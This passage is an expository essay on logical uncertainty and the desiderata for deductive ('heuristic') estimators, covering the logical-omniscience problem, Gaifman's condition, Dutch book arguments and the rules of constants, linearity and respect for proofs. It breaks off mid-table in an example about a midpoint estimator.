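# Desiderata for estimators of logical uncertainty under bounded reasoning

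## What does it mean to estimate a mathematical fact?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth logic and computation have already fixed, but which the reasoner has not worked out. For almost everyone, the claim that the trillionth digit of π is even is an example. People can often give a good answer to such a question without having proved anything about it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in a billion integers of that size is prime. The interval contains a trillion integers, so about 1,000 of them should be prime, and one can be quite confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving those bounds may require brute force on numbers with more than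 400 million digits each.

Mathematicians and physicists reason like this all the time, and often successfully, but they have no written rules for it, as they do for proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether such rules could exist. It is unclear what would count as a satisfactory answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observed in *Logical Induction* that the usual tactic is to list properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have, called desiderata, and then look for patterns and conflicts among them. For a procedure that estimates mathematical quantities, desiderata include estimating a constant as itself, estimating a sum as the sum of its terms' estimates, staying consistent with proofs and avoiding errors that the procedure could have predicted.

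### Logical uncertainty and the weather

Garrabrant and colleagues describe two ways that someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs can still be unsure what it will output. The person may not know the input, because a coin toss they did not see decided it. Or they may know everything about the set-up but not have done the calculation, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. They could work out the digit just by thinking, without observing anything new, but someone has to look at the coin to learn how it fell.

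Uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is mostly like uncertainty about the coin, because the forecaster lacks measurements that more thought cannot supply. But suppose the forecaster has entered a full set of starting values into a simulation of the atmosphere. Arithmetic now determines the temperature that the simulation will print for tomorrow, and a forecaster who cannot wait for the run to finish is logically uncertain about it. Practical cases usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, describes logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs, which fits the position of the forecaster waiting for the simulation.

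The literature on estimation takes the subjectivist view that a probability reflects the information an observer has, so even a fact that could not have been otherwise can be given a probability. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Although the coin has already landed, an observer who knows only this procedure gives heads a probability of 1/2, one who knows that the bias is p gives it p, and one who saw the coin gives it 0 or 1. An uncalculated digit is also already fixed, and a person with no information about it can reasonably give equal probability to each value from 0 to 9.

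The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The gambler might give one party a 52 per cent chance of winning an election, give the trillionth digit of π a 50 per cent chance of being even, and treat the two as uncorrelated. The ordinary axioms of probability don't allow the estimate for π, because they require certainty about every logical truth. This is one reason logical uncertainty needs its own requirements.

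### Sampling cases and reasoning from structure

An inductive estimate comes from examining some cases and assuming that the others resemble them, while a deductive estimate comes from working out a quantity's likely value from its definition. The prime count above is a deductive estimate, made without testing a sample of those enormous integers.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference between inductive and deductive estimators with a problem about averages. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, a little over a billion. An inductive estimator scores m of them, chosen at random, and divides the total by m. A deductive estimator might start by presuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score carries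 no information about another's, which makes its initial estimate 0. If it then scores m numbers, it adds up their scores, counts every other number as 0, and divides the total by 2^30.

Suppose that 1,000 numbers total +40. The inductive estimate is 0.04, and the deductive estimate is about 0.00000004. The inductive estimate depends heavily on how the 1,000 numbers were chosen, since they stand in for a billion others, while the deductive estimate requires only that they be terms in the sum. According to the Center's account, the deductive estimate could still be very bad, because it presumes that the scores are unrelated. If they are related, someone would have to supply an argument showing how.

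Sampling is usually the better method when the aim is only to get close to the right number. If a program outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs, and no overlooked consideration can upset that conclusion, as one could with a deductive estimate. Christiano and colleagues grant this in their 2022 paper but give two reasons for wanting deduction anyway. First, deduction can sometimes handle rare events that sampling can't. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, whereas reasoning about structure can sometimes do it quickly. Second, sampling shows that a program outputs 1 but not why, and the sample average would be the same if someone had scrambled the program's code beyond recognition without changing its outputs.

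The argument from rare events is hard to dispute. The argument from explanation rests on an intuition that the paper does not manage to define. Banning randomness, for example, does not capture this intuition, because a fixed list of random-looking test inputs would give estimates as good as random sampling does and explain just as little. The boundary between inductive and deductive reasoning therefore remains informal, though clear cases on either side are easy to find.

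### The deductive estimator

A deductive estimator is a program that takes a formally written mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π = {π₁, …, πₘ} and returns an estimate of Y based on those arguments. Several papers use the term "heuristic estimator" instead. The estimate is written G(Y | Π), where G stands for "guesser". An argument π is a formal piece of reasoning or computation, such as a complete proof, a calculation of one term in a long sum, or an observation that two parts of an expression tend to rise and fall together.

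We can think of Π as a state of knowledge, everything that somebody has worked out about Y so far. It has to be a set because an argument short of proof is open to revision. If Alice gives a reason to think a claim is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to return one number that accounts for both.

The estimator uses only the arguments it receives. It does not search for better ones or calculate the answer itself, even where that would be easy. So although G(2 | Π) should be 2 whatever Π contains, Christiano and colleagues do not require G(2·2 | Π) to be 4, since Π may not include the multiplication. This rule separates finding arguments, which may take ingenuity or years of computer time, from producing an estimate based on the arguments already in hand. It also means that an estimate can be badly wrong because the arguments were poor, even if the estimator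 is sound.

The definition alone is very weak. A program that ignores its inputs and always returns 0 satisfies it, so only the desiderata separate good estimators from useless ones.

### The comparison with a proof verifier

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a given mathematical statement. Verifiers exist and work well, and Christiano and colleagues use them as the model for what they want to build.

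| Proof verification | Deductive estimation |
|---|---|
| Proof verifier | Deductive estimator |
| Formal statement | Formal expression |
| Purported proof | Set of arguments |
| Formal language for proofs | Formal language for arguments |
| Soundness and completeness | Desiderata for the estimator |
| Accept or reject | Estimate of the expression |

A verifier that receives a bad proof of a true theorem rejects it without searching for a good one. Similarly, an estimator uses only the arguments it has, without searching for others.

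A mathematical statement, such as "there are infinitely many twin primes", is true or false, while an expression, such as the number of twin primes below a million, has a value. Estimation covers statements as well, because any statement has a corresponding expression that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The estimate of that expression is the estimated probability that the statement is true.

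An estimator has to combine arguments, which may point in opposite directions, whereas a verifier never has to combine proofs because one valid proof settles a statement permanently.

Logicians have long had formal languages for writing proofs, but nobody has yet produced a language and an estimator that together handle the whole range of informal arguments mathematicians find convincing. Designing both is part of the problem to be solved.

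A verifier is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and complete if every statement that follows from the axioms has some proof that it accepts. These tests do not carry over directly to estimators, because an estimate of 90 for a quantity whose value is 78 is wrong but may still be the best that the available arguments support. The desiderata therefore set out what makes an estimator good. One of them is that if an argument proves that a quantity lies between two bounds, the estimate should lie between them too.

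In the 2022 version of the comparison, the verifier outputs "no verdict" until it receives a valid proof or disproof, and then outputs "proved" or "disproved". An estimator always returns a number, even when Π is empty.

### A worked example: twenty digits

Christiano and colleagues use a small sum to show how an estimator should behave. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, ..., √120. Y has a definite value that anyone with a calculator can find.

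With no calculation at all, each of the twenty digits could equally well be anything from 0 to 9. The average of those ten possibilities is 4.5, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. (Strictly, even this needs a short argument that points out the twenty terms and the default of 4.5 for each.) Now let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. The proof can be as simple as checking that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. The estimator should replace one 4.5 with a 5 and leave the other nineteen alone. Feeding in the remaining proofs one after another gives this sequence:

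| Proofs received | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 to √104 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| √101 to √110 | 37 + 10 × 4.5 | 82 |
| √101 to √120 | sum of all twenty digits | 78 |

The final estimate is the true value, but the first proof moves the estimate half a point further from it, even though the proof is correct and relevant. No one could have predicted this from what was known at that stage.

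The table also shows why the procedure is deductive. The first ten digits average only 3.7, so a person reasoning inductively might suspect that the sixth digits of square roots tend to be small and lower the guess for the remaining ten. The estimator in the example keeps its estimate for each of those at 4.5, because a proof about √101 has no bearing on √111. Arguments in real applications would be far more complicated than these partial calculations, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the estimator should do with them.

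### Circuits and hard problems

General mathematical expressions are unwieldy, so much of the technical work concerns Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit C takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, combines them through a network of logic gates such as AND and OR, and outputs a single 0 or 1. Its acceptance probability, p(C), is the fraction of the 2^n inputs on which it outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues proposed circuits in 2022 as a simple but challenging test bed, hoping they would lead to general arguments much as propositional logic leads to richer logics.

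For example, a circuit C might have three inputs, x, y and z, and three gates. One gate computes x AND y, another computes y AND z, and the third computes the XOR of those two results, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Both AND gates output 0 unless y is 1, in which case they output x and z. The circuit therefore outputs 1 exactly when y is 1 and x differs from z. This happens for two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so p(C) = 1/4. This reasoning about y is a deductive argument, and in this case also a proof. An inductive approach would run the circuit on random inputs and count the 1s.

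Anyone can check eight inputs by hand, but a circuit with 300 input bits has more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms. Researchers use standard terms from computer science to describe how hard it is to find such a circuit's acceptance probability.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Algorithms that do so are usually considered fast. Trying every possible input to a circuit does not run in polynomial time, because each additional input bit doubles the work.

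A problem is *#P-hard* (read "sharp-P-hard") if it is at least as hard as counting the variable settings that make a logical formula true. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for a wide range of counting problems. Computing p(C) exactly is #P-hard because p(C) times 2^n is the number of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1.

PP is the class of problems that ask whether a majority of cases satisfy a condition, for example whether p(C) is greater than 1/2. Sampling answers this easily when p(C) is 0.3 or 0.7, but it doesn't help when a single input out of 2^300 determines the answer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Computer scientists generally believe that P and PP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer every majority question, so no polynomial-time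 estimator can have properties that would let it do so.

### Why the question came up

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning machine-learning systems with human interests, took up the problem because it wants to explain what programs and neural networks do. *Returning to ARC*, a statement by its executive director, points out that anyone can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves problems of some simple type, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. According to ARC's *Research update*, tight proofs about interesting behaviour in large networks are out of reach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this partly to the difficulty of proving a lack of structure, even in something as familiar as the digits of π. ARC hopes that short arguments can explain a network's behaviour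 where no short proof exists, and an estimator would turn those arguments into numbers.

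## Why not simply demand the axioms of probability?

An obvious way to say what makes a collection of estimates good is to require that they obey the ordinary axioms of probability. For statements, as opposed to quantities, the axioms are short. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, define a probability on sentences as a function μ that gives every sentence of a formal language a non-negative number and meets two conditions:

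- If φ is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of the language's symbols, then μ(φ) = 1.
- If φ and ψ cannot both be true, then μ(φ or ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

An assignment that meets both conditions is coherent. Since "φ or not-φ" is valid, the conditions also give μ(not-φ) = 1 − μ(φ).

Anyone who obeys these conditions knows all of logic. Suppose that φ implies ψ. Then φ and not-ψ cannot both be true, so μ(φ or not-ψ) = μ(φ) + 1 − μ(ψ). No probability exceeds 1, so μ(φ) ≤ μ(ψ). If ψ also implies φ, the same reasoning gives μ(ψ) ≤ μ(φ), so the two sentences have the same probability. This holds even if no one has noticed that φ and ψ are equivalent, and however long the shortest proof of their equivalence is.

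Facts about numbers are not valid in this strict sense, because they follow from the axioms of arithmetic rather than from logic alone, but this makes little difference. Let A be the conjunction of the few axioms needed for calculation. A implies the result of every correct calculation, so a coherent reasoner who gives A probability 1 must also give every such result probability 1. Such a reasoner must be certain that the trillionth digit of π is even or certain that it is odd, so the gambler who gives "even" a 50 per cent chance has broken the axioms of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner should avoid extreme probabilities for mathematical statements that haven't been proven true or false, but a coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every provable statement, including those that nobody has proved.

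Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) quotes the philosopher Haim Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1903, Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Mersenne's mistake was an ordinary one for a competent mathematician, but together with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, it implies that 0 = 1.

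### From Savage to Garber

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the bet could pay. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it. His worry is understandable, because deciding how long to think about a bet is a further decision, and thinking about that decision also has a cost.

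Another statistician, I. J. Good, wrote about probabilities that change through thought alone, which he called "evolving" and later "dynamic". His standard example was chess. The rules and the position on the board settle whether White can force a win, so a coherent probability for a forced win is 0 or 1. A player's estimate still changes as she analyses lines of play, although she learns nothing new about the board. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good (1950) and the philosopher Clark Glymour (1980) with the observation that only a logically omniscient reasoner can have beliefs that satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem.

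Glymour illustrated the difficulty with Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess, and physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. Let H be general relativity and E the fact that Mercury's orbit has this excess shift. Learning E should change the probability of H from μ(H) to μ(H | E) = μ(H and E)/μ(E). But physicists already knew E, so μ(E) = 1 and μ(H | E) = μ(H), which means that on this calculation E gave H no support.

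Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replies that what Einstein learned in 1915 was that H implies E. This could not be news to an ordinary coherent reasoner, who would already be certain of it. Garber therefore adds new sentences of the form "H implies E" to the language and treats each one as having no internal structure. To connect them to the old sentences, he requires a reasoner to give probability 0 to the case where H and "H implies E" are true but E is false. He proves that coherent assignments exist in which the new sentences have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner who is already certain of E can then become more confident of H on learning that H implies E.

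This repair is only partial. The reasoner no longer has to know which theories imply which facts, but still has to recognise every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not", however long. The proof also shows only that confidence in H *can* rise. How far it should rise depends on the reasoner's prior probabilities, which the axioms constrain little.

### Sentences about every number

The two conditions constrain only finite combinations of sentences, so for some property B of natural numbers, a coherent reasoner can be certain of B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, while giving probability 0 to "every number has B". Logic allows this because some interpretations of the language contain "non-standard" numbers beyond 0, 1, 2, ..., and B may fail for one of these. Hutter and colleagues construct such a case by placing all the probability on an interpretation where B fails at a single non-standard number.

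A condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964 closes the gap. With 0, 1, 2, ... as the available names for numbers, it reads:

μ(for all x, φ(x)) = lim (n→∞) μ(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)).

The condition lets a reasoner learn a general law from its instances. A law implies each of its instances, so after n confirmed instances its probability is its original probability divided by the probability that all n instances hold. Suppose the law's original probability is 0.01. If the probability that all n instances hold falls towards 0.01 as n grows, the law's updated probability climbs towards 1, but if the instances' joint probability levels off at 0.02, the law's never exceeds one half.

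Hutter and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an interpretation separating if any two different functions that the language can name differ on some object that the language can also name. An assignment can confirm every general law that holds in some separating interpretation if and only if it satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating interpretation. They name the positive-probability requirement after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero.

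A stronger form of Cournot's requirement demands a positive probability for every sentence that is true in at least one interpretation. This can conflict with Gaifman's condition. In a language whose only name is *a*, the sentence "*a* has property p, and something lacks p" can be true, but only if some object has no name. Under Gaifman's condition, the sentence's probability depends only on named objects, so it is 0.

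Gaifman's condition strengthens the omniscience requirement for arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A finite calculation settles each instance, so a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic gives each true instance probability 1. If the conjecture is true, every finite run of instances has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the conjecture. If it is false, some instance fails, and the conjecture gets probability 0. Repeating the argument for sentences with more quantifiers shows that the reasoner must be certain of every truth about the natural numbers, including some that have no proof from the usual axioms.

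### Two coherent assignments

Some assignments satisfy all these conditions. Hutter and colleagues build one by listing every sentence that is true in some separating interpretation. For the *i*th sentence on the list, they choose one such interpretation and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true. The result is coherent because each interpretation is a complete and consistent description of a world. It satisfies Gaifman's condition because every chosen interpretation is separating. Every sentence on the list also gets at least the weight of its own interpretation.

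The proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to calculate it. Making the list requires knowing which sentences can be true, which no algorithm can decide.

Demski starts from a random process that draws sentences one at a time, forever, from a simple distribution favouring short ones. It rejects any sentence that contradicts those already accepted. The probability of a sentence S is the chance that S is eventually accepted. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent set and can be drawn at every step, so it is accepted with probability 1. A contradiction is never accepted. If the accepted sentences include "S or T", they cannot also include both "not-S" and "not-T", so at least one of S and T is eventually accepted. This is the main step in showing that the probabilities add correctly.

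No algorithm can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski's approximation searches for contradictions for a limited time. In round t, a program draws random sentences, spends time t looking for a contradiction after each draw, and discards the latest sentence if it finds one. The round ends when S or not-S appears. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rare, and the fraction of rounds that end in S converges to the right probability for S.

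But the program cannot determine how close it has come at any stage, and no cleverer program could do better. Suppose that a program E always came within 1/4 of some coherent assignment that is certain of basic arithmetic. Write a program D that runs E on the sentence "D outputs 1". If E returns 1/2 or more, D outputs 0, and otherwise D outputs 1. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.) D always finishes, so basic arithmetic proves what its output is. If D outputs 1, the sentence has probability 1, so E must have returned at least 3/4, in which case D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, the sentence has probability 0, so E must have returned at most 1/4, in which case D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so E cannot exist. No algorithm can guarantee even this rough an approximation, however much time it is allowed. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the same problem by comparing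 the implications of a theory to a tree that outgrows any container.

Demski's assignment also does not satisfy Gaifman's condition, a property that Hutter and colleagues secured. Under his assignment, the probability of a general law need not approach 1 as instances of the law accumulate. No modified version could satisfy the condition for arithmetic and still have a program that converges to its probabilities, because that program would converge to the truth about every arithmetical sentence, which is known to be impossible.

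### Three digits of π

Satisfying the axioms of probability remains difficult even when a reasoner has only finitely many beliefs. It is no longer impossible, but it takes a lot of computation.

Consider the trillionth, two-trillionth and three-trillionth digits of π, and let a, b and c record whether each is even or odd. A reasoner who has calculated none of them gives probability 0.8 to each of the claims "a differs from b", "b differs from c" and "a differs from c". There are eight ways to fill in the parities, which fall into four kinds:

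| Parities | a differs from b | b differs from c | a differs from c | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | no | no | no | 0 |
| Only a stands apart | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Only b stands apart | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Only c stands apart | no | yes | yes | 2 |

At most two of the three claims can be true, so their probabilities in a coherent assignment add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4. Checking the estimates in pairs would not reveal the problem, because any two of them are coherent together. For example, a reasoner can coherently give 0.8 to both "a differs from b" and "b differs from c" by giving probability 0.8 to b differing from both a and c, and 0.2 to all three being the same.

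With n basic claims, the full table has 2^n rows, so checking it row by row soon becomes impractical. The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any distribution over the rows yields the probabilities assigned to a given set of formulas built with "and", "or" and "not". Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves them.

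The problem is at least this hard because, when a single formula is given probability 1, the question becomes whether any row makes the formula true, which is the original NP-complete problem. A short certificate also exists, even though a distribution over all 2^n rows is far too long to write down. By a result from linear programming, if m stated probabilities are consistent, then some distribution that uses at most m + 1 rows produces them. Georgakopoulos and his co-authors also showed that the problem stays NP-complete when every formula is an "or" of at most two basic claims or their negations. Without probabilities, that case has a fast algorithm, so the probabilities add difficulty.

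Even a consistent finite list of probabilities for sentences usually leaves the probabilities of other sentences open. Hutter and colleagues give conditions under which probabilities for some sentences extend to all of them, and recommend the extension closest to a chosen starting assignment in relative entropy. This is a reasonable way to choose among coherent assignments, but a reasoner still has to do the computation needed to find one.

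### The betting argument and a bookmaker's limits

The best-known reason to accept so demanding a standard is the Dutch book argument, which Bruno de Finetti made central to the theory of subjective probability. In this argument, a reasoner who gives a claim probability 0.8 is willing to buy or sell, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker can sell the reasoner in the last example one ticket for each of the three claims. The reasoner pays £2.40 and gets back either nothing or £2, losing at least 40p whatever the digits are. De Finetti showed that a reasoner is exposed to a set of bets that is certain to lose if and only if the reasoner's prices are incoherent.

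The argument is persuasive for the three tickets, but much less so for the gambler who will pay 50p for a ticket on the trillionth digit being even. If the digit is odd, logic and arithmetic permit no other outcome, so the purchase counts as a certain loss. But a bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) takes up a complaint by the philosopher Ellery Eells that de Finetti's constraints are implausibly strong, because the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Losing to such a bookmaker is like losing a bet on a coin to someone who has already looked at it, which doesn't show that one half was an irrational price.

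Ian Hacking had drawn the distinction in 1967, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", published in the same journal issue as Savage's paper. The Dutch book argument tests bets against a list of possible outcomes. De Finetti's list contains whatever is logically possible. Hacking proposed to use whatever the person does not know to be false. For the gambler, both parities are possible in this sense, and a 50p ticket wins in one case and loses in the other. The three tickets lose in all eight cases, so they are still a mistake for anyone who can fill in the table. Of these bets, only the ones that seem foolish count as mistakes under Hacking's version.

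This standard has a serious drawback, however. Hacking did not require a person's knowledge to include its consequences. Someone may know p, know that p implies q, and still not know q, because they have never put the two together. That is realistic, but it means that the standard requires less of people who have noticed less, and a person who never thinks anything through can still meet it.

Another reply is to keep the bets but limit the bookmaker's computing power. If finding the flaw in a set of prices takes more computation than anyone has, the flaw may do no harm. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, examines models in which the traders who look for riskless profits have limited computational resources. However, a fact may be hard to find but easy to use. Factoring 2^67 − 1 without a computer took great labour, but a bookmaker who happens to have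 the two factors needs only one multiplication to win a bet about whether the number is prime. Banning every exploitable price would again require omniscience, since for every false claim some fast bookmaker has the right answer written down in advance. Logical induction, an approach to learning from mathematical experience, requires only that no efficient bookmaker win without limit over time. This allows any number of bad prices early on, so it gives little guidance about a single estimate today.

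### What a limited reasoner owes

Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, accept logical omniscience as a requirement on ideally rational people. This position is consistent, and an ideal can be useful even if nobody attains it. But someone who guesses 50 per cent for an uncalculated digit makes a very different error from someone who prices the three tickets at 80p each, though both fall short of the ideal. A standard for limited reasoners should at least distinguish between these errors.

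Gaifman returned to the problem forty years after his paper on quantifiers, in "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004). As Demski summarises the proposal, a reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and its beliefs need to be consistent only with deductions whose steps all lie in that set. Suppose the set includes "2^67 − 1 is prime" but no statement about the number's factors. Mersenne may then give primality a high probability without violating the requirement. If the set grows to include Cole's multiplication and the steps that connect it to primality, the probability must fall to 0. The proposal replaces an unlimited consistency requirement with a definite one, but how much it requires depends on which sentences someone chooses for the set.

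In Demski's approximation, a program that cannot find a proof of a statement within its time limit treats the statement like an unprovable one and judges it by how well it fits the evidence, given the connections found so far. A general law whose proof is too long to find would then tend to gain probability as its instances are verified, though Demski says making this precise would need further assumptions. This is close to how mathematicians treat Goldbach's conjecture. But the result depends on the order in which the program searches, so two equally good programs with the same time limit may disagree.

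Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein present the problem as a research agenda in "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" (2015). They want a reasoner that can act as though it knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. They review earlier results and conclude that no satisfactory theory exists, so they mostly list open questions about the requirements such a reasoner should meet.

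The deductive estimator avoids part of the difficulty, because its set of arguments Π specifies what the reasoner knows. Christiano and colleagues require coherence only to the extent that those arguments reveal the logical connections. If Π contains only the argument that roughly one in ln N of the integers near N is prime, then about 2 per cent is a reasonable estimate for "2^67 − 1 is prime". If Π also contains Cole's factorisation, the estimate should be 0, because the factorisation overrides the density argument even though that argument is still sound.

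This resembles Hacking's proposal, except that estimates are judged against Π instead of what a person has noticed. Anyone can read Π and check whether an estimate takes proper account of it, whereas what a person has noticed is private and depends partly on luck or laziness. An estimator that has received the factorisation can be faulted for ignoring it.

An estimator should meet some requirements even without an argument for them. Its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms whatever Π contains, because the expression itself shows the connection. If a connection takes a proof to establish, the estimator has to respect it only once it has a suitable argument. Coherence relative to Π can still take a lot of computation. As probabilistic satisfiability shows, a few short arguments can impose constraints that are easy to state individually but very hard to reconcile,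 so a fast estimator may be unable to satisfy everything that its arguments jointly imply.

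## What must an estimator do with constants, sums and proofs?

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues started from the idea that an estimator should behave like an expectation, meaning the average value of a quantity over the possibilities an observer can't rule out. They turned this into three exact requirements:

- Constants: for every constant number c and every Π, G(c | Π) = c.
- Linearity: for all expressions X and Y, all constants a and b, and every Π, G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
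- Respect for proofs: anyone who has a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π.

Their list also includes a rule that repeating or reordering arguments should not change the estimate, which holds automatically when Π is a set. Two other rules, both informal, cover irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities.

Respect for proofs is stated only for the lower bound 0 because the other two requirements extend it to every other bound. Suppose someone proves X ≥ 5. Then X − 5 ≥ 0, so some argument π guarantees that G(X − 5 | Π) ≥ 0. Linearity and the constants requirement give G(X − 5 | Π) = G(X | Π) − 5, so G(X | Π) ≥ 5. An upper bound h works the same way, with h − X in place of X − 5.

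### Constants

A constant here is a number written out in the expression, such as 2 or 4.5. The term can't cover every expression with a fixed value, because every expression an estimator handles has one. The sum of twenty digits in the worked example, for instance, has the fixed value 78. If the requirement applied to that sum, the estimator would have to return 78 before anyone had calculated a single digit. It would also have to return the exact value of every other expression it handles, which would again amount to logical omniscience.

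This is why Christiano and colleagues do not require an estimator to give 4 for 2·2, which is a calculation rather than a written-out number. The estimator is still allowed to work it out, and any sensible program could do so unaided. But if easy arithmetic were required, there would have to be a cut-off, and it is hard to see where to put one. Cole's refutation of Mersenne was also a single multiplication, of a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one.

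With a = 2 and X = 2, linearity seems to give G(2·2 | Π) = 2·G(2 | Π) = 4, so the example works only if the formal language distinguishes multiplying an expression by a numerical coefficient from multiplying two expressions that both happen to be 2. A footnote by Christiano and colleagues relies on a similar distinction. G(1 | Π₁) always equals 1, yet constants and linearity do not imply that multiplying an expression Z by G(1 | Π₁) leaves the estimate of Z unchanged. As an expression, G(1 | Π₁) is a program that must be run to produce a value, and an estimator that has no argument about that value cannot treat the expression as the number 1.

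The constants requirement is needed to rule out the program that ignores its inputs and always returns 0. That program satisfies linearity, since 0 = a·0 + b·0, and respect for proofs, since 0 ≥ 0. It fails only the constants requirement, because it returns 0 for the expression 2.

### Sums

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means for any probability distribution, as long as the means are finite. The mean of X + Y is the sum, over all possible cases, of its value in each case times the probability of that case. Each term splits into a part from X and a part from Y, and adding up the parts separately gives the mean of X plus the mean of Y. The calculation doesn't depend on whether X and Y tend to rise and fall together.

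The mean of a product does depend on that. Let X and Y be bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2:

| Relation between X and Y | Mean of X + Y | Mean of XY |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always different | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the two means can therefore work out the mean of the sum, but the mean of the product could be anything from 0 to 1/2. This is why Christiano and colleagues have no exact rule for products like the linearity rule for sums. Any such rule would have to assume something about how the factors are related, as the presumption of independence does.

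Linearity also implies that an estimator's best guess for a quantity should be its mean rather than its most likely value. Take the earlier estimate of about 1,000 primes among a trillion very large integers, and give each integer a score of 1 if it is prime and 0 if it isn't. The mean score for each integer is one billionth, and these means add up to 1,000. The most likely score for each is 0, which would give a total of 0 primes. The drawback of using means is that an estimate can be a value the quantity could not have, like the estimate of 4.5 for a decimal digit.

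### An estimator that guesses halfway

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the need for linearity with an estimator they consider extremely unreasonable. It accepts only proofs of bounds, and returns the midpoint between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound that the proofs in Π establish for an expression. If Π contains no bounds, it returns 0.

This midpoint estimator respects proofs, because the midpoint always lies within the proven bounds. It narrowly fails the constants requirement, since it returns 0 for the expression 2 until someone supplies the trivial proof that 2 lies between 2 and 2, and it has a more serious problem with sums.

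Let A and B be two bits with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about either bit or about how they are related. A reasonable estimator would give 1/2 for each bit and 1/4 for AB, the case where both are 1. But the only bounds that anyone can prove for AB are 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimator returns 1/2. The same happens for the other three combinations:

| Product | Equals 1 when | Reasonable estimate | Midpoint estimate |
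|---|---|---|---|
| AB | both bits are 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A(1 − B) | only A is 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1 − A)B | only B is 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (1 − A)(1 − B) | neither bit is 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total of the four estimates | | 1 | 2 |

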